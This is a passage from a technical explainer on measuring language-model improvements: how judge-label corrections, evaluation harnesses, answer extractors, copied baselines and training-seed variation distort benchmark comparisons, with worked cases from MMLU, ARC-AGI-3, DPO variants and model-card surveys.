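In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made the error much larger and gave an interval that left the true value well outside it. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

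Fiedler proposes comparing the correction's denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, between the two models before sharing labels. For Mistral Large in biology, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which is a clear warning against sharing. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges, so the check showed no clear problem, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen in both cases. Passing the check isn't enough to justify sharing labels when the models are nearly tied.

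The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving. The version of PPI++ in the table used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, so labelling each model separately doesn't have to take more labels. Separate labels are safer for a comparison before and after DPO, because preference tuning can change the length and style of answers and therefore the judge's mistakes. Small gaps still can't be measured with a reasonable number of labels. When Fiedler doubled the labels to about 430 maths answers from each model, the PPI++ interval for Mistral Large still ran from −5.0 to +3.4 points.

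## Checking that the compared scores were produced the same way

Two developers can run the same benchmark with different harnesses and get different scores for the same model. Suppose a developer measures model A with harness $h$ and copies model B's score from a card whose authors used harness $k$. Writing $A_h$ for model A's expected score on harness $h$, and so on, the expected gap is

$$A_h - B_k = (A_h - B_h) + (B_h - B_k).$$

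The first bracket is the gap between the models. The second is the effect of the harness change on model B's score. If B scores 4 points lower on $k$ than on $h$, the comparison is skewed by 4 points in A's favor. Repeated runs and extra questions narrow the interval around the total, but they don't change the second bracket, which is a systematic error that none of the confidence intervals described so far include.

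### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. LLaMA's developers had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used an evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI. Stanford's HELM project had a third version of the code.

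The prompts were nearly identical, although EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring rules differed more. The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest, even if some other output was more probable. HELM had the model write its answer and counted anything other than the correct letter as wrong. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

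| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points on the original program and trails it by 3.9 on EleutherAI's. The question-sampling error of each score is only about 0.4 points. Adding a constant to the leaderboard's scores wouldn't correct them, because EleutherAI's rule lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about 7.

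EleutherAI's contributors then changed their code to match the original numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can therefore refer to two measurements, depending on the harness version.

### How the harness asks the question

Post-trained models take their input in a chat template, fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. Many templates also insert a default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that evaluators can overlook. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared a prompt that specified an answer format with one that didn't, but the default system prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, already specified that format.

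The same model is unusually sensitive to prompt wording. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that wrapping each question in meaningless placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15 points.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change a score substantially. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding a single example to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training.

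On multiple-choice benchmarks, the harness may or may not show the model the options. In the multiple-choice form, the model sees lettered options and answers with a letter. In the completion form, it sees only the question, and the harness compares how probable each option's text is as a continuation. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and ran the models themselves:

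| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard (completion) | Llama 3 model card (multiple choice) | OLMES (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The leaderboard and the Llama 3 card both used 25 worked examples, so both could label their results "25-shot ARC-Challenge", even though the two models look equal in one set of results and are 11 points apart in the other.

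### How the harness finds and scores the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a program called an answer extractor has to find the final answer in the text, and the choice of extractor can change the measured gain from training. In an example from Lyu, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response to an ARC-Challenge question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics put the letter B in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematical answers. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the second correct. Over 500 questions, Lyu measured a gain of 30.6 points from the training with that extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that also accepts answers stated in the text.

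Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's own extractor. Pooled over all 46 comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from the answer format. When language models read the responses in place of Lyu's extractor, the figure was 77%.

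The size of the effect depends on the models and the benchmark. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Extractors that read only boxed answers caused almost no distortion on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where models box nearly all their answers before and after training. Lyu chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks, so 82% isn't an estimate of the error in the developers' published scores.

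The comparison was badly wrong even though both models in each pair went through the same harness. In the notation above, $A_h - B_h$ depends on $h$ when the harness suits one model's writing style better than the other's. DPO also changes how a model writes, so the same error could affect the before-and-after columns of a model card, though Lyu studied only reinforcement learning.

Text that a model generates after its answer can also distort its score. In a discussion of Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to a DROP question and then generated another passage. The scorer evaluated the whole text instead of just the "10". The leaderboard's staff replied that they had found further faults in the DROP scoring.

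After extraction, the harness must check whether the answer matches the reference. This is difficult in mathematics because the same quantity can be written in many ways. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared two graders on MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The table gives the instruction-tuned model's lead over its base model in points.

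| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Depending on the grader, post-training seems to have damaged Qwen3-14B seriously or not at all. Changing the grader also turns Kimi K2's lead into a deficit, but 0.4 points is only two problems.

Scores also depend on how attempts are combined. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its average over four attempts is about 50%, but its pass@4 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, is about 94%. An average over many attempts estimates the same quantity as a single attempt, so those two scores can be compared with each other but not with pass@4.

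### Length limits, tools and benchmark versions

A length limit can penalise one model much more than another. The one-training-example paper found repetition at the end of about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500, and about 40% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, compared with 2% for a small instruction-tuned Llama model. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the limit may never give a final answer. Training that only teaches the model to stop properly is useful and will raise its score, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

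Giving a model tools changes what a benchmark measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules, and scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes one set-up in which the model could write and run code. For a maze game, Astra built a navigation program and then added modules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which the human testers did not have.

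Versions of a benchmark can differ in difficulty even when the harness is the same. On ARC Prize's standard harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on what was presumably the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its main results. Small changes in the questions or reference answers can also affect scores. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports shifts of several points from changes in prompt templates, the selection of AIME problems and the format of AMC answers. It also notes that model cards often lack the hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) that would identify the exact version.

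### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue.

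| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from 36 to about 80 points, depending on the setting. Effort also affects scores far more on the Standard harness, so a score from it means little without the effort setting.

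Only the Standard figure can be compared fairly with other developers' models, because that harness gives every model the same interface. Many people nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't name the harness, which was the Provider Adapter.

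OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its own settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in its products. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

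A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's software may well care more about the score from the second harness. But that score reflects both the model and its provider's memory system, so a fair comparison would require testing each rival with the equivalent features from its own provider. ARC Prize plans to label and report both results from now on.

### Copied baselines

Developers often fill competitors' columns in a results table with published scores, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 system card. This saves money and avoids the suspicion that the developer ran competitors' models badly, but any differences between the harnesses carry over into the comparison. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, citing Google's Gemini Ultra announcement as an example.

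Tu and colleagues reran seven published reasoning models with one scoring program, matched decoding budgets and 32 attempts per problem. The 14 published scores they checked differed from the rerun scores by a median of about 4.5 points, with eight higher and six lower. Open-RS3 on AIME 2024 had the largest difference, with a published score of 46.7% and a rerun score of 30.9%. Some of this variation is decoding noise on small benchmarks, and some developers deliberately used other settings. In either case, copying a published score into a new table also copies the discrepancy.

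A baseline can also be too low when the same team runs both models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism in 2025 in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers. Two of them were the one-training-example paper and *Spurious Rewards*. A summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the others as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, VeriFree, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

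Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the starting model, before training, with official or standardised results, and found that most of the papers' scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated starting model. They suspected that unsuitable temperatures, short length limits, missing worked examples and poor answer extraction had lowered the starting models' scores.

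Their first case was Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the training rewarded answers at random. Their starting score on MATH-500 was about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 64.3%. Measuring the gains from the higher baseline has a large effect:

| Training reward | Reported gain (points) | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
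|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| One training example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The right-hand column isn't a corrected result, though, because it subtracts a baseline score measured on one harness from trained models' scores measured on another, which is the mistake this section describes. A better harness might have raised the trained models' scores too, so the essay casts doubt on the reported gains without showing that they were absent. Settling the matter would require running both checkpoints on one harness, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release checkpoints and the output for every question.

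Its other argument is that if a better prompt improves the untrained model as much as training does, the training hasn't been shown to improve reasoning. This applies even when all the scores come from the same harness. The one-training-example paper itself provides evidence for this, since including a single example in the prompt raised the score by 24.4 points.

In a follow-up post, Spurious Rewards agreed that papers report different baselines and that this makes absolute scores hard to compare, but maintained that its results held across several prompts. It also reported that a meaningless placeholder prompt scored higher than every existing prompt it tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. This makes it hard to say what the model's "correct" baseline is.

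The wider dispute over gains from random rewards is unresolved. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that these gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models and largely vanished on AIME 2025. It lists three competing explanations for them: a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits, test problems in the pretraining data, and the strength of the starting model.

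### What the OLMES standard fixes

A shared specification makes copied numbers safer. OLMES, from Ai2, covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and its developers publish the prompts and code. It specifies:

- the exact prompt format and five hand-picked worked examples for each benchmark
- which questions to use, with a fixed random sample of 1,000 for most of the larger sets (MMLU keeps all 14,042)
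- how to adjust the probabilities in the completion form, where longer answers would otherwise be at a disadvantage
- both the completion and the multiple-choice form for every model, with the better result as the score
- details such as numerical precision, a 2,048-token limit on inputs, and an MMLU average that gives each of the 57 subjects equal weight.

Using the better of a model's multiple-choice and completion scores lets one table include weak models, which can't yet answer with a letter, and strong models, which score much higher when they do. For example, Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice form and 69.0% in the completion form.

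The sampling rule makes scores less precise. At 80% accuracy, 1,000 questions give an interval of ±2.5 points, compared with ±0.8 for all 10,042 HellaSwag questions. Gu and colleagues argue that prompt formatting usually causes larger differences than the extra questions would resolve. That is a good argument when the scores come from different harnesses, but OLMES fixes the formatting, so the extra questions would help to separate close models within it.

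The 2024 specification is for base models. It doesn't specify how to extract answers from generated text or how to divide a prompt into chat messages, the choices that caused the trouble in Lyu's experiment. It also doesn't control batch size or processor type, so rounding differences can still change a few answers.

### Rerunning a comparison

The evaluator first needs the exact checkpoint and its chat template, the harness version, the full prompts with any worked examples, the benchmark files, and the decoding settings, including the number of attempts. If the developer saved the model's outputs, the evaluator can check the scoring without running the model. Scoring those outputs again with the same program should give exactly the published number. If it doesn't, the fault is in the scoring or the files.

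The next step is to reproduce the published baseline before testing any new model. If the reproduced baseline is 5 points too low, a new model that is no better than the published baseline will appear to be 5 points ahead. When the reproduced and published scores differ, changing one setting at a time will usually reveal the cause.

How close is close enough depends on run-to-run variation. The questions are the same, so question-sampling error doesn't belong in the calculation. If the published score is an average of $K_1$ runs and the new one an average of $K_2$, with run-to-run standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the scores are compatible when they differ by less than

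$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{K_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{K_2}}.$$

Two of Tu and colleagues' reruns on AIME 2024 illustrate this, since the published and new scores are both averages over 32 attempts. With a standard deviation of 5 points per run, the tolerance is about 2.5 points. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 50.0% as published and 51.6% in the rerun, so the result counts as reproduced. Polaris-7B scored 72.6% as published and 66.5% in the rerun. That 6.1-point difference would exceed the tolerance even at the largest standard deviation possible with 30 independent problems, so something in the set-up must have differed. If a card doesn't give the number of runs, the safest assumption is a single run.

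Passing this test doesn't prove that the harnesses are equivalent. Ai2 measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA for its reasoning models. With that much variation, a single published run and the mean of five new ones can differ by 3.2 points and still pass, so a harness effect of 1 or 2 points would go unnoticed. Estimating the discrepancy to within ±0.6 points, half of Olmo Hybrid's gain on GPQA after DPO, would take nearly 50 runs on each side. It takes far fewer runs to use the published baseline only as a check on the set-up, and then compare two new runs, one per model, on the same harness.

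The evaluator should then compare the two models question by question, starting with questions where only one model's response was marked right. Reading a few dozen of these responses will show whether those marked wrong contain wrong answers, right answers that the extractor missed, or text cut off at the length limit. The share of responses in which the extractor finds any answer can also reveal a problem. Lyu required at least 50% for each model and a difference of no more than 20 points between them, but those limits are too loose for a claim about one or two points. If the extractor misses 3% of one model's answers and 1% of the other's, that alone can create a gap of up to 3 points, reached if the first model's missed answers were all right and the second's were all wrong.

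## Retraining with other seeds

A comparison that controls for the questions, decoding, judge and harness can support a claim about a checkpoint. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training seeds, and the only way to measure that variation is to retrain the model with other seeds.

### What a training seed changes

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on them, and applies those changes. The seed sets the order of the examples. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so training on the same examples in a different order leads to a different final model.

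Depending on the recipe, the seed also sets the starting values of new weights, the parts of the network that dropout switches off at random, and the examples that a run draws from a larger pool. If a method trains on the model's own answers, the seed affects those answers too. A DPO stage that updates all the weights of an existing model adds no new ones, so without dropout the seed changes only the data order. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, some of which start from random values set by the seed.

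The same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. The seed controls the random draws but not the rounding, which can vary with the processor and software in training, as it can in text generation. The resulting difference in the weights is tiny after one step but affects every later step. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same seed gave a different model on other hardware and library versions. A card that lists "seed 42" therefore doesn't give outsiders enough information to recreate the checkpoint.

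### What several models per method add

Suppose two methods produce equally good models on average, and the scores from each have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. If a researcher trains one model per method, the gap between the two scores has a 95% range of ±2.8 points. With $k$ models per method, and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across seeds, the standard error of the gap between the averages on a fixed benchmark is

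$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}.$$

Training five models per method would narrow the range to ±1.2 points. Evaluating the same two checkpoints again removes only decoding noise. A researcher who has trained one model per method can't estimate $\sigma_A$ or $\sigma_B$, and so can't tell from the results whether the gap is due to chance.

Part of the variation across seeds comes from the limited size of the benchmark, because two equally capable retrained models may get different questions right. If they differ on a share $d$ of the $n$ questions, that alone gives scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2n}$ across seeds, or 0.6 points on GSM8K when $d$ is 10%. Adding questions reduces this part of the variation, but not the part due to differences in ability between seeds. The error from the choice of questions remains however many seeds are used, because every retrained model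 answers the same ones.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many changes to DPO's loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. IPO, for example, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SimPO drops the frozen reference model and adjusts for answer length. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives in a single codebase. All runs started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model and learned from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. Each method got five seeds, for 100 runs in total, and greedy decoding on GSM8K kept decoding noise low. Some of the results were:

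| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with its standard error. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 62% if the tests were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.26%. No alternative beat plain DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of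 about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Its power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, and the paper claims 80% power for effects of 0.8 standard deviations, which it equates with one point. With five seeds per method, a t-test at the 5% level would detect an effect of that size only about 20% of the time. Reaching 80% takes an effect of about 2 standard deviations, or about 3.4 after the Bonferroni correction. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, those effects are 4.6 and 7.7 points. (One point is only 0.4 standard deviations.)

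A variant with a real gain of 3 or 4 points would therefore usually have failed the test. The 95% interval for ORPO's gain is about +1.3 to +6.9 points before correcting for the 19 comparisons and about −2 to +10 after. The corrected interval is consistent with no gain and with one large enough to be useful.

The SimPO result is also weak because Li used unsuitable settings, training for three epochs (passes over the training data) with SimPO's main parameter, $\beta$, at 0.1. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, had found that this combination makes SimPO collapse, and instead used the original $\beta$ of 2.5 for one epoch. Li's five seeds measure SimPO's score at Li's settings well enough, but they don't show how it performs at suitable ones.

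### How much of the reported spread came from seeds

An appendix to the same paper describes a bug that had disabled the seeds. PyTorch, the software library used for training, has a component that shuffles the examples, and it uses seed 0 unless told otherwise. Li's code never passed on the training seed. Every run saw the examples in the same order, so the runs for the non-RL methods were copies of one another, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds that really differed:

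| Method | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 48.9 | 51.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 2.2 |

(The standard deviations here use the usual formula for a sample, which divides by one less than the number of runs. The paper's own figures for these methods divide by the number of runs and come out lower.)

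A single run can mislead because KTO's ranking depends on the seed. It beats every IPO run with seed 123 but loses to two of the three DPO runs with seed 456. DPO's original 51.2% was also lucky, since none of the three corrected runs reached 50%.

These reruns also give a better comparison of IPO with DPO than the 100-run experiment does. All three IPO models beat all three DPO models, by 3.2 points on average (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 4.8). This result needs replication because it is one comparison picked out of several and is based on few runs, but it suggests a gain larger than the one point that Li attributes to the loss function.

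It is unclear whether the bug also affected the 100 runs. According to the paper, 12 of the 20 methods had exactly the same final training loss with all five seeds, which suggests that each of them produced five identical models. Yet the results table gives every method a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. If the 12 methods did produce identical models, none of their reported spread is due to the seed, and only the other eight methods can be used to measure seed variation.

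Repeated evaluation of identical models can't explain the figures either. On 1,319 questions, independent variation in the answers gives a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, and 18 of the 20 reported values are higher. Perhaps Li repeated the experiment after fixing the bug and left the sentence about identical losses in place. That would fit SimPO's average of 38.2 in the large experiment, which is close to the 38.7 from the corrected reruns and far from the original 43.4. Li doesn't say whether this happened, so the 15 corrected runs are safer evidence of how much seeds matter.

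### A ranking that changes with model size

Seeds are only part of what a method claim has to cover. Li also trained the five methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Model before this training | 31.2 | 75.8 |

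Supervised fine-tuning falls from first place to last, and SimPO rises from last to first. (An online reinforcement learning method called SGRPO scored higher still at the smaller size, with 58.0%, but Li didn't train it at 7 billion.)

The larger models date from before the fix, and Li didn't retrain them, so the right-hand column amounts to one run per method. If seeds matter as much at 7 billion parameters as they did for KTO at 1.5 billion, gaps between single runs have a 95% range of about ±6 points. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is outside that range, but its 2.0-point lead over DPO is well inside it. A more lenient answer extractor also moves SimPO down to fourth and brings all five methods within 5 points of one another.

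The larger models were trained with LoRA, while the smaller ones had all their weights updated. Li tried both methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and found little difference, which makes LoRA a less likely cause of the reversal. But at that size, most answers were in the wrong format and no method scored above 19%, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The gap between methods also depends on the benchmark. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods Li tested on MATH, which included SGRPO but not IPO, scored within 0.5 points of one another, compared with 19 points on GSM8K. With a standard error of 0.6 for a single score, the MATH ranking is meaningless. More seeds would make the GSM8K result at 1.5 billion parameters more precise, but they wouldn't show whether it holds at another size or on another benchmark.

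### Seed variation next to question-sampling error

In an early large experiment on training seeds, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. The models saw the data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The paper describes the variation across seeds as generally well below the 95% interval for the choice of questions, but this compares one standard deviation across seeds with 1.96 standard errors for the questions. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, seed variation was larger on 5 of the 14 benchmark versions, including MMLU. However, the models scored close to chance on MMLU, so that comparison may not apply to better models.

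Lu and colleagues found very little variation across three seeds in post-training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with their own version of DPO, and scores ranged from 77.6% to 78.0% on GSM8K, from 60.3% to 60.7% on IFEval, and from 34.0% to 35.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval range also includes noise from sampled answers and the judge.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training sets to improve the scores, then retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than this 7.7-point range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

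The reported estimate of training variation is roughly twice the ±3.4 points given for the choice of questions, apparently based on comparing that figure with the 7.7-point range. On a comparable scale, the standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points and the standard error from the questions is about 1.7, a ratio of about 2.5. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes the scores follow a bell curve, but two are nearly equal and the third is low, which doesn't resemble one.

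| Experiment | Benchmark | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | HellaSwag | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues | GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Madaan and colleagues | MMLU | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | GSM8K | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Li, DPO after the fix | GSM8K | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Li, KTO after the fix | GSM8K | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 1.7 |

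The values in this table vary too much for any one of them to serve as a default for another recipe. On GSM8K alone, the standard deviation across seeds ranges from 0.2 to 2.2 points. A paired comparison would cancel part of the error in the right-hand column, but none of the seed variation.

The low-scoring Greek run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. All three models still reasoned in Greek almost every time, so a property can be stable across seeds even when accuracy isn't. One accuracy effect, a difference of 6.9 points between types of training recipe, held up because Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it across 15 separately trained models instead of from a single pair.

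### When one run in a group collapses

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in online DPO, where the model writes new answers during training and a judge chooses between them. They tested two ways of selecting the answer pairs, random selection and an "active" method that looks for informative pairs, with several models, datasets and judges, for a total of 54 settings with three seeds each. For each setting, they measured how much training changed the average score on seven standard benchmarks.

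The standard deviation across seeds was below 1 point in 41 of the 54 settings and between 14 and 19 points in nine others. One of the nine, a small Gemma model with random selection, had an average change of −9.6 points and a standard deviation of 15.9, consistent with two of its three runs hardly changing and the third losing about 28 points. The other eight fit the same pattern, and Oh and colleagues attribute the large deviations to collapsed runs. If one run collapsed in each of the nine settings, that would be about 6% of the 162 runs.

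A win rate can hide such a collapse. One Gemma model ended up returning only empty answers, while its win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model used in training, rose above 70%.

One collapsed run out of three can also decide a comparison between methods. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses, because in harmlessness training they occurred only with random selection. Judging from their figures, across all their experiments six of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and three of 81 with active selection. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

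### What model cards leave out about failed runs

Choi and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a recipe fails, because many people rerun a published recipe on their own data instead of using the published checkpoint. In October 2026 they examined the model cards of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and of 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. Two models in each group had no card.

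| Content of the card | Random sample (198 cards) | Most downloaded (98 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings such as the learning rate | 129 | 33 |
| A fixed seed | 110 | 22 |
| Evaluation scores | 144 | 48 |
| Results from more than one training run | 3 | 0 |
| How often training fails | 0 | 0 |

Most of the cards that list a seed give 42, the default in Hugging Face's training software, which automatically generated half of the cards in the random sample. Three of 198 cards report several runs (1.5%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 4.4%), so the practice is rare even at the upper end of that interval. The collection also includes classifiers and search models, so these figures aren't for chat models alone.

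Choi and colleagues tested how training recipes behave when rerun. They trained nine models, from the small BERT-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on four amounts of data, and ran each of the 36 combinations of model and data amount 59 times, for 2,124 runs. Each model had to decide whether an answer to a question contained made-up information. They counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of answer) was below 70%. Guessing gives 50%.

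One of the recipes trained RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several scoring close to chance. The average was 88.4%, a score almost none of the runs had. Averaging more runs would have given a more precise estimate without showing that some runs failed. Adding a standard deviation helps less than one might expect, because the same value could come from moderate variation across all runs or from a few total failures.

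The researchers then tested several rules for deciding whether a recipe is safe to rerun, meaning it fails at most one time in ten. They applied each rule to about half of a recipe's runs and checked the failure rate in the rest.

| Rule for approving a recipe | Approved after 5 runs (of 36) | Approved after 59 runs | Approvals with over 10% failures in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average is at least 70% | 27 | 27 | 48% |
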